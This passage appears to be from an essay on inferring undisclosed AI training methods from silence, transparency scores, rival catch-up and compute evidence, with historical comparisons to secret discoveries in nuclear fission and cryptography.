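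The best-known measure of openness is a yearly index that scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose where their data came from. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies scored zero for basic information about their models, including size and architecture.

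The fall in the average score exaggerates the decline in openness, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies that scored poorly. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, for example, reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025.

A company's score on the index doesn't show whether it shares its ideas. DeepSeek scored in the bottom half, although it had published the most useful account of how to train a reasoning model. The index also covers topics unrelated to new methods, such as energy use and a product's effects on its users.

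Disclosure is increasing in some areas. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its agents, and how it allocates its compute. Such figures would help outsiders judge whether the company is speeding up, but would not reveal a training method or how much compute went into a particular model.

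### Silence and declared withholding

A company that says nothing about a technique may be using it, may have tried it and failed, or may never have thought of it. When a company announces that it is withholding something, outsiders at least know it exists.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

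The statement is strong evidence of undisclosed results, partly because both companies had contacted the government, which mentioned the discoveries in its own announcement. It is much weaker evidence of an undisclosed idea in AI. The "methods" are probably ways of attacking the cryptography, which would be dangerous to publish whatever kind of model had found them. The unreleased models might use a new approach to reasoning, or they might be larger versions of models already on sale. Two companies succeeded separately, which suggests that neither needed a secret the other lacked, although both could have found the same one.

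With o1, OpenAI combined the two kinds of secrecy. It announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and it published charts showing that performance rose with compute, but it said almost nothing about the details of the training. It also said that it would hide the model's raw reasoning from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of the reasons.

### Was there ever much to hide?

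Another test is whether rivals catch up. If a company without access to a secret method soon builds an equally good system, either the method wasn't necessary or others could find it too.

In the summer of 2024, this test suggested that leading developers had few important secrets. In July, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that performed about as well as the best closed models on many standard benchmarks. It was an ordinary dense Transformer rather than a mixture of experts, and Meta had used well-known kinds of post-training. Some observers concluded that any competent team could build a leading model if someone paid for the compute.

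That conclusion was reasonable for the models then on sale, but it doesn't show that the closed companies had no better methods. Meta trained the model on nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer with that much compute can match a more efficient rival by using more of it. A secret method that cut the compute needed to a third would have been very valuable, but the comparison would not have revealed it. Meta also published much less about its training data than about its architecture, so the simple architecture may have given a misleading impression of how the model was made.

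The more serious problem is that rivals can be compared only on released products. OpenAI released o1 seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B came out, so it must already have had the method behind o1 while people were arguing that there were no secret methods.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released the first version of o1 on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was barely ahead of o1 on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 79.2%) and behind on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.7%). *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the result when it counts R1 as having surpassed o1. Still, DeepSeek had closed most of the gap in that time.

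R1 showed that a surprisingly simple recipe, built almost entirely from known parts, was enough, but OpenAI may have used a different one. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote after the release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. That leaves open whether o1 also relied on ideas DeepSeek did not find, and OpenAI has never published its recipe for comparison.

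The four months that DeepSeek took measure how quickly a strong team can rebuild a method after learning that it exists, not how long secrets in AI last. OpenAI's secret lasted longer than 130 days, because that count starts at o1's release and leaves out the time OpenAI needed to develop and test the model. DeepSeek also knew that reinforcement learning could produce long, useful reasoning, that the gains were large, and that more compute would increase them. A research team with that knowledge can keep trying until something works, whereas a team without it may give up after the first failures or never start. A method that no product has revealed could therefore stay secret for much longer.

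Researchers and engineers also take ideas with them when they change companies. Nolan cites an analysis by the data company Zeki of researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026. A quarter of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These companies probably know a good deal about each other's unpublished methods. If so, the similarity of models from several closed companies is poor evidence against undisclosed methods, because the companies may all be using the same ones.

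### The lag of open-weight models

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. If a closed company had a secret that was essential and hard to rediscover, the gap in the abilities it affects would probably keep growing. A gap of months fits better with secrets that others soon rediscover, or with no important secrets.

Compute alone could also produce a lag of this size. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year. A six-month lag then corresponds to a factor of about 3.2, so a closed company with 3.2 times as many chips could stay six months ahead using the same methods. A steady lag could also come from a series of undisclosed methods, each of which spreads within six months while the company finds the next, so an outsider couldn't distinguish the two explanations from the lag alone.

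The lag in released models can also be misleading in two ways. Some open-weight developers train on the outputs of closed models, which lets them reproduce an ability without knowing how its inventor achieved it, so they appear to have caught up in methods when they have only matched the results. Closed companies also have models that they haven't released. OpenAI's perplexity chart includes one, and Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses with others. An open-weight model that is a few months behind the best released model may be further behind the best unreleased one.

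## What can be inferred when no new idea has been published?

Outsiders can't inspect a closed developer's methods, so they often reason from what they haven't seen. Historians call this an argument from silence. Applied to planning, it has three premises:

1. If a leading developer had found an important new method for planning, the developer would have published it or somebody would have leaked it.
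2. Outsiders would have recognised the method as important.
3. Outsiders have seen no such method, apart from the reasoning training that DeepSeek described in January 2025.

The conclusion is that probably no such method exists.

Arguments from ignorance aren't always fallacies. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, find that the textbook examples are merely weak, and that some versions have the same structure as ordinary inductive arguments. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) discusses the best-known example, a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog does nothing while somebody takes a racehorse from its stable at night. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the thief. The inference is good because most dogs bark at strangers; if this dog never barked at anybody, its silence would not have been evidence.

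### When absence is evidence

In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober used fossils to work out how strong the evidence from a failed search is. If two species share an ancestor and evolution is gradual, animals intermediate between them must once have lived. Palaeontologists often look for their fossils and find none. Sober concluded that this is evidence against a common ancestor, but usually very weak evidence, because so few animals become fossils that the search would probably have failed even if the intermediates had existed.

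The strength of the evidence is a *likelihood ratio*: how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that a true hypothesis guarantees a trace of some kind. Let *a* be the chance that a search finds a trace if there is one, and *q* the chance that a misleading trace exists although the hypothesis is false. After a search that finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of the hypothesis being false is

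(1 − *aq*) / (1 − *a*)

If *a* and *q* are both 0.1, which is plausible for fossils, the ratio is 1.1, and the failed search hardly matters. Finding nothing at a village site is much stronger evidence, because people leave a lot of pottery behind and pottery lasts. Raising *a* to 0.8 gives a ratio of 4.6, so an empty dig is fairly good evidence that nobody lived there.

For an AI method, *a* is the chance that it becomes public and outsiders recognise it. The first two premises together amount to the claim that *a* is high.

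Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this account doesn't fit the practice of geologists and palaeontologists, who appeal to missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. Brewer thinks the practice is justified because it leads them to investigate their background assumptions. This is useful here because someone who hears "they would have published it" can check how often that company publishes anything.

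### Would a new method become public?

According to the historian Gilbert Garraghan, as reproduced on the blog Scriptural Mormonism (2024), an argument from silence requires that the silent writer would certainly have known about the alleged fact and would certainly have mentioned it. A developer meets the first condition, since it knows its own methods. But it is doubtful that it would certainly have published a new idea, since leading companies hold back research that could help competitors, as OpenAI did with o1.

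Madsen and Yousefi, researchers at the London School of Economics, suggest that silence often reflects a conflict between what a source wants to say and outside constraints on what it can say. Many AI researchers would like credit for a discovery, but their employers can forbid them to publish. An outsider therefore cannot tell from silence alone whether a researcher has made no discovery or is bound by a confidentiality agreement.

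The usual argument against a secret new idea is that it would have leaked, but the chance of a leak depends a lot on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows a method has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance of a leak that year is about 10% if 10 people know and about 87% if 200 do. A method that needs a large engineering team is therefore hard to hide for long, while a small group could keep a simple trick to itself. Secrets may also become easier to keep as AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people will need to know them.

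### Would outsiders recognise it?

Even a published method can go unnoticed. Someone reading the earlier papers behind DeepSeek's recipe one by one would have found no obvious breakthrough. Scale-dependent innovations, such as the correction to Kaplan's rule, are especially easy to miss, because a university group that tests one on a small model may see no gain.

Defenders of the second premise can answer that outsiders can notice a method's effects without understanding the method. A model that plans much better than other models will attract attention as soon as people use it. This is a good reply for released products, but it doesn't cover models that a company keeps to itself.

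The third premise depends on where people have looked. For decades, archaeologists found no convincing evidence of people in the Americas before about 13,500 years ago, and many concluded that nobody had lived there earlier, but discoveries at other sites have since strongly challenged that view. Someone who has read the main English-language papers from five American companies has similarly searched only part of the field.

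People also sometimes argue that a company has no hidden method because nobody has made a good case that it does. Eva and Hartmann (2017) show in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that, under certain conditions, the lack of an argument for a hypothesis is itself a good argument against it. Here, that lack would be strong evidence only if somebody outside the company could probably have made a good case had the method existed.

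### How far silence should move an estimate

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a new planning method, and then sees no publication or leak. If the developer has no method, silence is certain (ignoring false rumours). If it has one, silence has some probability *s*. Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate:

0.3*s* / (0.3*s* + 0.7)

The inputs to the table's four cases are all illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The last case is of a different kind, in which silence is not certain even if no method exists.

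| Case | Chance of silence with a method | Chance of silence without one | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such methods usually come out | 0.2 | 1 | 8% |
| Such methods usually stay secret | 0.8 | 1 | 26% |
| Half of such secrets come out each year, and three years pass | 0.125 | 1 | 5% |
| A once-active research topic goes quiet | 0.6 | 0.3 | 46% |

In the first two cases, people who start from the same 30% probability and observe the same silence end up at 8% and 26%. They disagree only about how well companies keep secrets, so evidence about past secrets might resolve the disagreement, but arguing about the silence won't.

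Whether outsiders would recognise a new method matters as much as whether it is kept secret. If a new method has an 80% chance of becoming public, but outsiders would recognise only half of the methods that do, they have a 40% chance of noticing it. There is then a 60% chance that they see nothing even though the method exists, so seeing nothing lowers an initial 30% estimate that it exists to about 20%. The estimate would fall to about 8% if outsiders recognised every method that became public.

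In the third case, the estimate falls to 18% after one year, 10% after two and 5% after three, assuming that the developer either had the method at the start or never finds one. But a developer can find a method at any time, and three years without a publication are no evidence about one it found last month. If a developer without a method has a 10% chance of finding one each year, the year-end estimate levels off at about 20% instead of falling towards zero.

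In the fourth case, silence instead raises the estimated probability of an advance, because a company that makes one may tell its researchers to stop publishing on that topic. Soviet physicists made an inference of this kind in the Second World War, when papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing. A topic can also go quiet because the approach failed or the researchers left, which is why the probability of silence without an advance is still 0.3. If a company stops publishing on nearly everything, silence becomes almost as likely without an advance as with one. If those probabilities are 0.9 without an advance and 0.95 with one, for example, the estimate rises only from 30% to 31%.

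### Why the same silence cannot support both sides

A lack of papers can't show both that a company has no new method and that it is hiding one. If publication would raise the estimated probability that a new method exists, its absence must lower that estimate, because the original estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by how probable each is.

The first case in the table illustrates this. There is a 24% chance that the method exists and is published, which would raise the outsider's estimate to 100%. There is a 76% chance that no method is published, which would lower it to about 8%. The weighted average is 30%, the same as the outsider's original estimate.

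The same rule applies when a company is quiet on a topic. If papers on the topic kept appearing instead, the estimate would fall from 30% to about 20%. So before drawing any conclusion, an outsider has to find out whether the company stopped publishing on the topic or never published on it.

The hypothesis that developers are hiding a new method is reasonable, but it becomes untestable if people use it to explain away every piece of missing evidence. Suppose someone attributes the lack of papers to secrecy, the lack of leaks to good security, and the lack of better products to a decision to hold them back. These observations are then just as probable with a hidden method as without one, so each likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 30% however long people wait.

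To make the claim that a company has a hidden method testable, its supporters have to say what the method would probably cause, and by when. Suppose they start with a 30% chance that the method exists. If it does, they give a 70% chance that within a year the company will release a model whose planning improves far more than its compute can explain. If it doesn't, they give a 20% chance. If such a model appears, the estimate that the method exists rises to 60%. If the year passes without one, it falls to about 14%.

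### The missing alignment plans

In late 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, made such an inference about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. OpenAI had published its plan for alignment research, but Anthropic and DeepMind had not. His colleague Rob Bensinger reported on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky doubted the two companies had secret plans, either better or worse than OpenAI's, and had the impression that "they don't have a plan at all".

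A company's silence is more informative about whether it has a good safety plan than about whether it has a new training method for AI planning, because a company with a good safety plan has reasons to publish it. Bensinger's post acknowledges reasons to be vague, such as not revealing insights that would help others build more capable AI, but a company could usually protect those insights and still publish an outline.

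One commenter doubted the conclusion. They would have been very surprised if either company had done very little strategic thinking, but less surprised if it had no agreed view or clear written document. Whether a company had a plan therefore depends partly on what counts as a plan, much as whether there is a hidden advance depends on what counts as a new idea.

The post also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans, and Bensinger offered to publicise any reply, especially one showing that Yudkowsky was wrong. This gave a company with a plan more reason to publish it, so silence after the challenge would be stronger evidence that it had no plan than silence before.

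### Other traces of a hidden method

A developer that publishes nothing about a method may still reveal it in other ways.

| Trace | What a hidden method might cause | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The company recruits several specialists in one narrow field | General growth, or a project that never works |
| Patents | An application describes the method, usually 18 months after filing | A defensive patent on something the company doesn't use |
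| Leaks | Staff describe the method or its results | Exaggeration, guesswork or marketing |
| Prices | The price of a given ability falls sharply | Cheaper chips, a smaller model, or sales at a loss |
| Replication | A rival gets the same result once it knows the result is possible | Both companies scale up a method that everyone knows |
| Jumps in ability | A model improves far more than its known compute would predict | Hidden compute, better data, or training aimed at the test |

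The absence of a patent is weak evidence that there is no new idea, because patent filings become public only after a delay and a company can keep a method as a trade secret. A jump in ability is harder to hide once a model is on sale, but it is also the sign most easily confused with the effect of extra compute, for the same reasons that secret methods are hard to find in public data on models.

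Leaks can spread quickly and stem from real work but still be wrong about the main point. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The rumours came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. They had solved a version of a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but had not solved either prize problem.

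Several traces are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. If two independent traces are each twice as probable with a hidden method as without one, the first raises an estimate of 30% to 46%, and the second raises it to 63%. If the second is a news story that repeats the rumour behind the first, the estimate should stay at 46%.

### OpenAI's unexplained proofs

During 2026, OpenAI's internal models solved a long series of open mathematical problems. The company published the proofs and some details of how it ran the models, but not how it trained them. That omission alone is almost no evidence for or against a new method, because OpenAI rarely describes its training in detail whether or not it has one. The results and the amount of compute they took are better evidence.

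In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said this was a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. This description makes it less likely that the result came from a specialised mathematical method or an elaborate harness. It is equally consistent with a larger model trained in a familiar way and with a new way of training.

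In September, the model proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids with friction move, a smooth flow pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI began training the model on August 28 and started the project on September 1, partly because of a "step change in performance". Four days is far too short to pretrain a leading model, so OpenAI probably started from an existing one. If so, the jump came mostly from post-training, which could have been a new method or more of the usual reinforcement learning. Better pretraining may also have helped, as OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest.

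The project also used a lot of inference compute. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculates that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is consistent with this estimate, although nobody outside the company knows what the internal model costs to run.

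People also steered the search by moving agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, giving them the model's own solution to a version of the Euler problem, and passing the best findings from one group to another. Because the search used so much compute and human direction, the September proof alone is weak evidence for a new planning method.

The next release is harder to explain by inference compute. On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium reasoning service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens per result and concludes that OpenAI can't have used 10,000 agents on each. It estimates that Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many tokens as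 a typical October result.

That average may leave out failed attempts, since OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If every failure also took three hours, the compute would be about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per problem with a result, which is still small compared with the September effort.

OpenAI's success rate may also have risen, but the evidence is poor. OpenAI published an earlier set of results in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quoted a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get those ten results. That would be a rate of 2%, against 9% in October, but the problems may not have been equally hard. Leech and colleagues also mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, which would make October's rate a decline.

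Some of the October results took much more compute than others. In one of the most important, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this proof didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of compute.

For most of the other results, the low compute suggests that the model itself had improved, not just that it had more time to think. The published material doesn't show what improved it. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Even complete records would show only how the model reasons, so outsiders would still have to guess how it learned to reason that way.

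Replication is some evidence against a secret that only OpenAI has. Buckmaster and Alpöge reached their Euler result with the help of language models and the proof-checking language Lean, apparently without OpenAI's new model. But they are expert mathematicians and may have done much of the planning themselves. A later case is better evidence. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a basic form of the logic problem that SAT solvers tackle, needs exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and its internal model had found the main algorithm on October 16. Like the cryptographic weaknesses, this is evidence against a secret that only one company had.

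The two Navier–Stokes efforts were not fully independent. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their approach. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, replied that its model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. TNW points out that outsiders can't verify these assurances. If such data did help, part of the gain came from data rather than a new idea.

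How much this evidence should raise the estimated probability of a new method depends on what additional training with known methods would have achieved. If the October results are twice as probable with a new method as without one, an estimate of 30% rises to 46%, but it stays at 30% if more reinforcement learning would have done just as well. Either way, the evidence bears only indirectly on planning in general, because reasoning training works best on tasks whose results a program can check, and many proofs are of that kind.

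OpenAI says it is working to release the model. Outsiders could then give it and an older model the same new problems with the same token limit, and measure how much better the newer model performs at equal inference compute. To learn whether a new method caused the difference, they would also need to know how much compute OpenAI used to train each model.

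## How did earlier secret discoveries show themselves to outsiders?

Outsiders can't yet check their guesses about how OpenAI trained its models. Guesses about older secrets are easier to check because some of the people who kept them have since explained what they knew and when. Nuclear fission and two discoveries in cryptography are among the best-documented cases.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1942

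In December 1938, scientists found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he nearly succeeded. Physicists at Columbia University delayed their own papers, and leading British physicists backed the plan, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. The French doubted that everybody would keep to the agreement, and they might lose both credit and research funding if others published first. They had probably also seen an American press release that wrongly said a Washington laboratory had already announced their result. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four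 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments.

Secrecy then came in stages. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on anything of military interest. American journals went on printing fission papers until the summer of 1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded editors to send such papers to a committee of physicists first. The committee, in which the American government took no part, approved the harmless papers and held back the rest.

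One unpublished American result was that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for building a reactor. German scientists later measured the absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but they never had enough of it.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov drew the best-known conclusion from the missing papers. In the popular version, told in Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he was serving in the army in 1942 when he noticed that nuclear articles had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he warned that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty"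 of abandoning the work.

Flyorov's inference was reasonable, but it depended on which journals he looked at. The lack of British and German papers meant little, because scientists there had stopped publishing on many subjects. In the United States, papers stopped on fewer subjects and while the country was still at peace, so physicists leaving for other war work can't easily explain it. But they also stopped before the government had a serious weapons project, so in 1940 an outsider should have concluded only that American physicists thought a bomb was possible enough to justify secrecy. Flyorov's stronger conclusion was true by 1942, but he could not have known that from the missing papers alone.

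Historians accept that Flyorov wrote such letters, and a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* repeats the story of the vanished articles. Whether the letters had any effect is much less clear. According to the museum's profile, nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter addressed to him. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, report that one letter reached Sergei Kaftanov, the government's representative for science, but that the fate of the originals is unknown.

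By then Moscow had better evidence. Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a Soviet spy had obtained a secret British report of July 1941, which said a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The report reached Moscow that October, but Soviet leaders did nothing with it at first, partly because the German army was approaching the city. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also thought the spies' information was too good and suspected a trap. Later intelligence about German work reached Stalin by another route, and in September 1942 he signed the order that restarted Soviet research. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also attribute the Kremlin's interest to secret reports.

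Soviet officials had earlier turned down a proposal from their own scientists. Shpinel' (2002) recounts in *Remarks on the paper by G A Goncharov and L D Ryabev* that he and a colleague filed a classified design for a uranium bomb in October 1940. Reviewers doubted that a nuclear explosion was possible, and the authorities refused the application in 1941. They granted it in December 1946, after the American bombs had ended the doubts. Officials apparently gave more weight to evidence that others were working on a bomb than to an argument that one would work.

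The spying also misled people inside the Soviet project. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so they credited him with remarkable intuition.

### Public-key cryptography, 1970–1997

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it.

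James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ proved in 1970 that this was possible in principle. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that it had seemed so clearly impossible that nobody had a reason to look for it. He changed his mind after finding a wartime report on a telephone system in which the recipient added noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtracted the same noise to hear the words.

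GCHQ's mathematicians spent three years looking for a practical method of public-key encryption. Then Clifford Cocks, a new recruit who had studied number theory, heard about the problem and solved it in half an hour, according to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999). In Cocks's method, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, N. The sender turns the message into a number M and sends the remainder after dividing M^N by N. Anybody who knows the two primes can recover M, but working them out from N takes far too long if they are large enough.

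| Discovery | At GCHQ | Published outside |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
| A practical method using prime numbers (RSA) | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
| A way to agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, by 1975 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead with the idea and three and a half with the RSA method. It kept its work secret for another 20 years. Managers considered announcing it in 1984 but dropped the plan during the scandal over *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoirs. Cocks described the work at a conference in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

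Before 1976, outsiders could see nothing. GCHQ would have published no research on the subject whether or not it had made the discovery, so its silence was no evidence either way. It also didn't use the method. Singh attributes this to the slow computers of the time, whereas Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, argues that the agency never understood what it had. Williamson wrote in an internal paper that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and needed help from somebody who knew more number theory, but he wasn't free, as an academic would have been, to ask any expert in the world. So a hidden method may have no visible effects because its discoverers don't trust it enough to use it.

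The first known trace of the secret discovery of public-key cryptography appeared only after academics had published the method. The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) claimed in a speech that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Diffie followed up the rumours and visited Ellis in 1982. When he asked how Ellis had invented public-key cryptography, Ellis replied, "You people did much more with it than we did." This gave Diffie good reason to believe in the earlier discovery, but it could no longer help anyone find the method, which was already public.

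Even the release of the papers in 1997 left some room for doubt, because GCHQ put electronic versions on its website and would not provide copies of the originals. Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts still believed the claims.

### Differential cryptanalysis, 1974–1994

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for banks and other businesses, with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The cipher scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, eight small tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four. The government published the whole cipher, including the tables, but nobody explained how IBM had chosen the numbers in them. Many people suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let someone break the cipher.

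Coppersmith (1994), a member of the design team, eventually gave a different explanation in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. He writes that by 1974 IBM knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept quiet because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack. The attack worked against many other ciphers, so revealing it would have reduced America's lead over other countries in cryptography.

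The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. Inside the cipher, the key is mixed with the message by an operation called XOR (⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For two pieces of text *a* and *b* and the same piece of key *k*,

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out of the difference between the two inputs to a table, so the attacker knows that difference without knowing the key. For any such difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 output differences. If the table spread the pairs evenly, each output difference would occur twice. In the first DES table, a certain input difference produces one output difference 8 times. The attacker can work out parts of the key by following likely differences through the rounds.

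IBM's rules allowed no output difference to occur more than 8 times out of 32, so each table that a pattern passes through multiplies its probability by at most 1/4. Other rules forced patterns through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 over the 12 rounds that an attacker has to follow. If the tables act independently, the probability of any pattern is at most about 1 in 4¹⁹, or one in 275 billion.

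Outsiders could study the finished tables, and some worked out several of IBM's rules from the numbers. They should have concluded that the designers had an undisclosed reason for their choices. But a hidden weakness and a hidden strength would both have left unexplained numbers, so IBM's silence gave them little reason to suspect a weakness rather than a strength.

Outsiders could tell the two apart once they rediscovered the attack. Some of the ideas appeared in 1988, in an attack on another cipher. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) then described an attack that breaks an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer. It is faster than trying every key for versions with up to 15 rounds, but full DES has 16 rounds. Biham and Shamir also noticed that DES was surprisingly resistant to the attack and that small changes made it much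 weaker. This was good evidence that the designers had known about the attack, four years before Coppersmith confirmed it.

### What made the secrets last

| | Fission | Public-key cryptography | Differential cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who knew | Physicists in many laboratories | Three discoverers, colleagues and managers, later the NSA | An IBM team of at least ten, and the NSA |
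| Motive for secrecy | Keeping a weapon from Nazi Germany | Giving adversaries no information | Protecting an American lead in cryptography |
| Staff movement | Refugees carried knowledge between countries | Ellis stayed at GCHQ under an oath of secrecy | Coppersmith was still at IBM in 1994 |
| Need to sell a product | None | None | IBM's customers needed the cipher, but not the reasons for its design |
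| Independent rediscovery | Weeks for some results, years for others | Two to six years | About 14 to 16 years |

Small groups and strict rules helped prevent leaks. In both cryptographic cases, the technical secrecy ended because other people found the same methods, rather than because of leaks. The secrets lasted as long as it took capable outsiders to ask the same question and answer it. In 1939, physicists in several countries had read about the splitting of uranium and could see that the next step was to count the neutrons. Groups in Paris and New York detected them within weeks of each other. By contrast, few people outside the intelligence agencies were working on cryptography in the early 1970s, and most of them had no reason to think a public key was possible.

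The motive for secrecy had more influence after outsiders rediscovered a method than before. A commercial secret loses most of its value once competitors have it too, but GCHQ stayed silent for two decades after rediscovery because its staff treated secrecy as a normal part of their work.

Today's AI companies have a product to sell, as IBM did, and many rivals working on the same questions, as the physicists of 1939 did. Their researchers also change employers far more freely than Ellis could. These conditions favour quick rediscovery, and DeepSeek matched o1's results within about four months of o1's release.

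Other conditions make AI secrets easier to keep. IBM's customers needed the complete cipher, but a closed AI company can sell a model's answers without letting anybody inspect the model. Small outside groups are also likely to miss innovations that depend on scale. A company can use a new model internally before selling it, and until then outsiders may see as little of it as they saw of GCHQ's work. Governments may also give companies reasons for secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI had a motive close to IBM's in the 1970s when they withheld their attacks on cryptography in December 2026.

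An important method behind a released model will therefore probably stay exclusive for months or a few years. A method that a company uses only internally, or keeps secret for national security, could stay exclusive much longer.

### Why these cases give no base rate

Three chosen cases can't show what share of important discoveries remains secret, or for how long, because historians can study only the secrets that came out. Outsiders would have the same three stories whether an agency had made three such discoveries and disclosed them all or made 30 and disclosed three.

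Disclosure can also depend on luck. GCHQ changed its policy in 1997 partly because Cocks was due to speak about RSA at a conference and would have had to lie if asked whether he had invented it. Singh thinks that without the academics, the agency might never have revealed the discovery. The NSA director's claim remains unresolved. Schneier wrote after GCHQ's announcement that nobody outside knew whether the NSA had developed public-key cryptography before learning of it from the British or the press. So even in this well-studied case, nobody knows how many times the method was discovered in secret.

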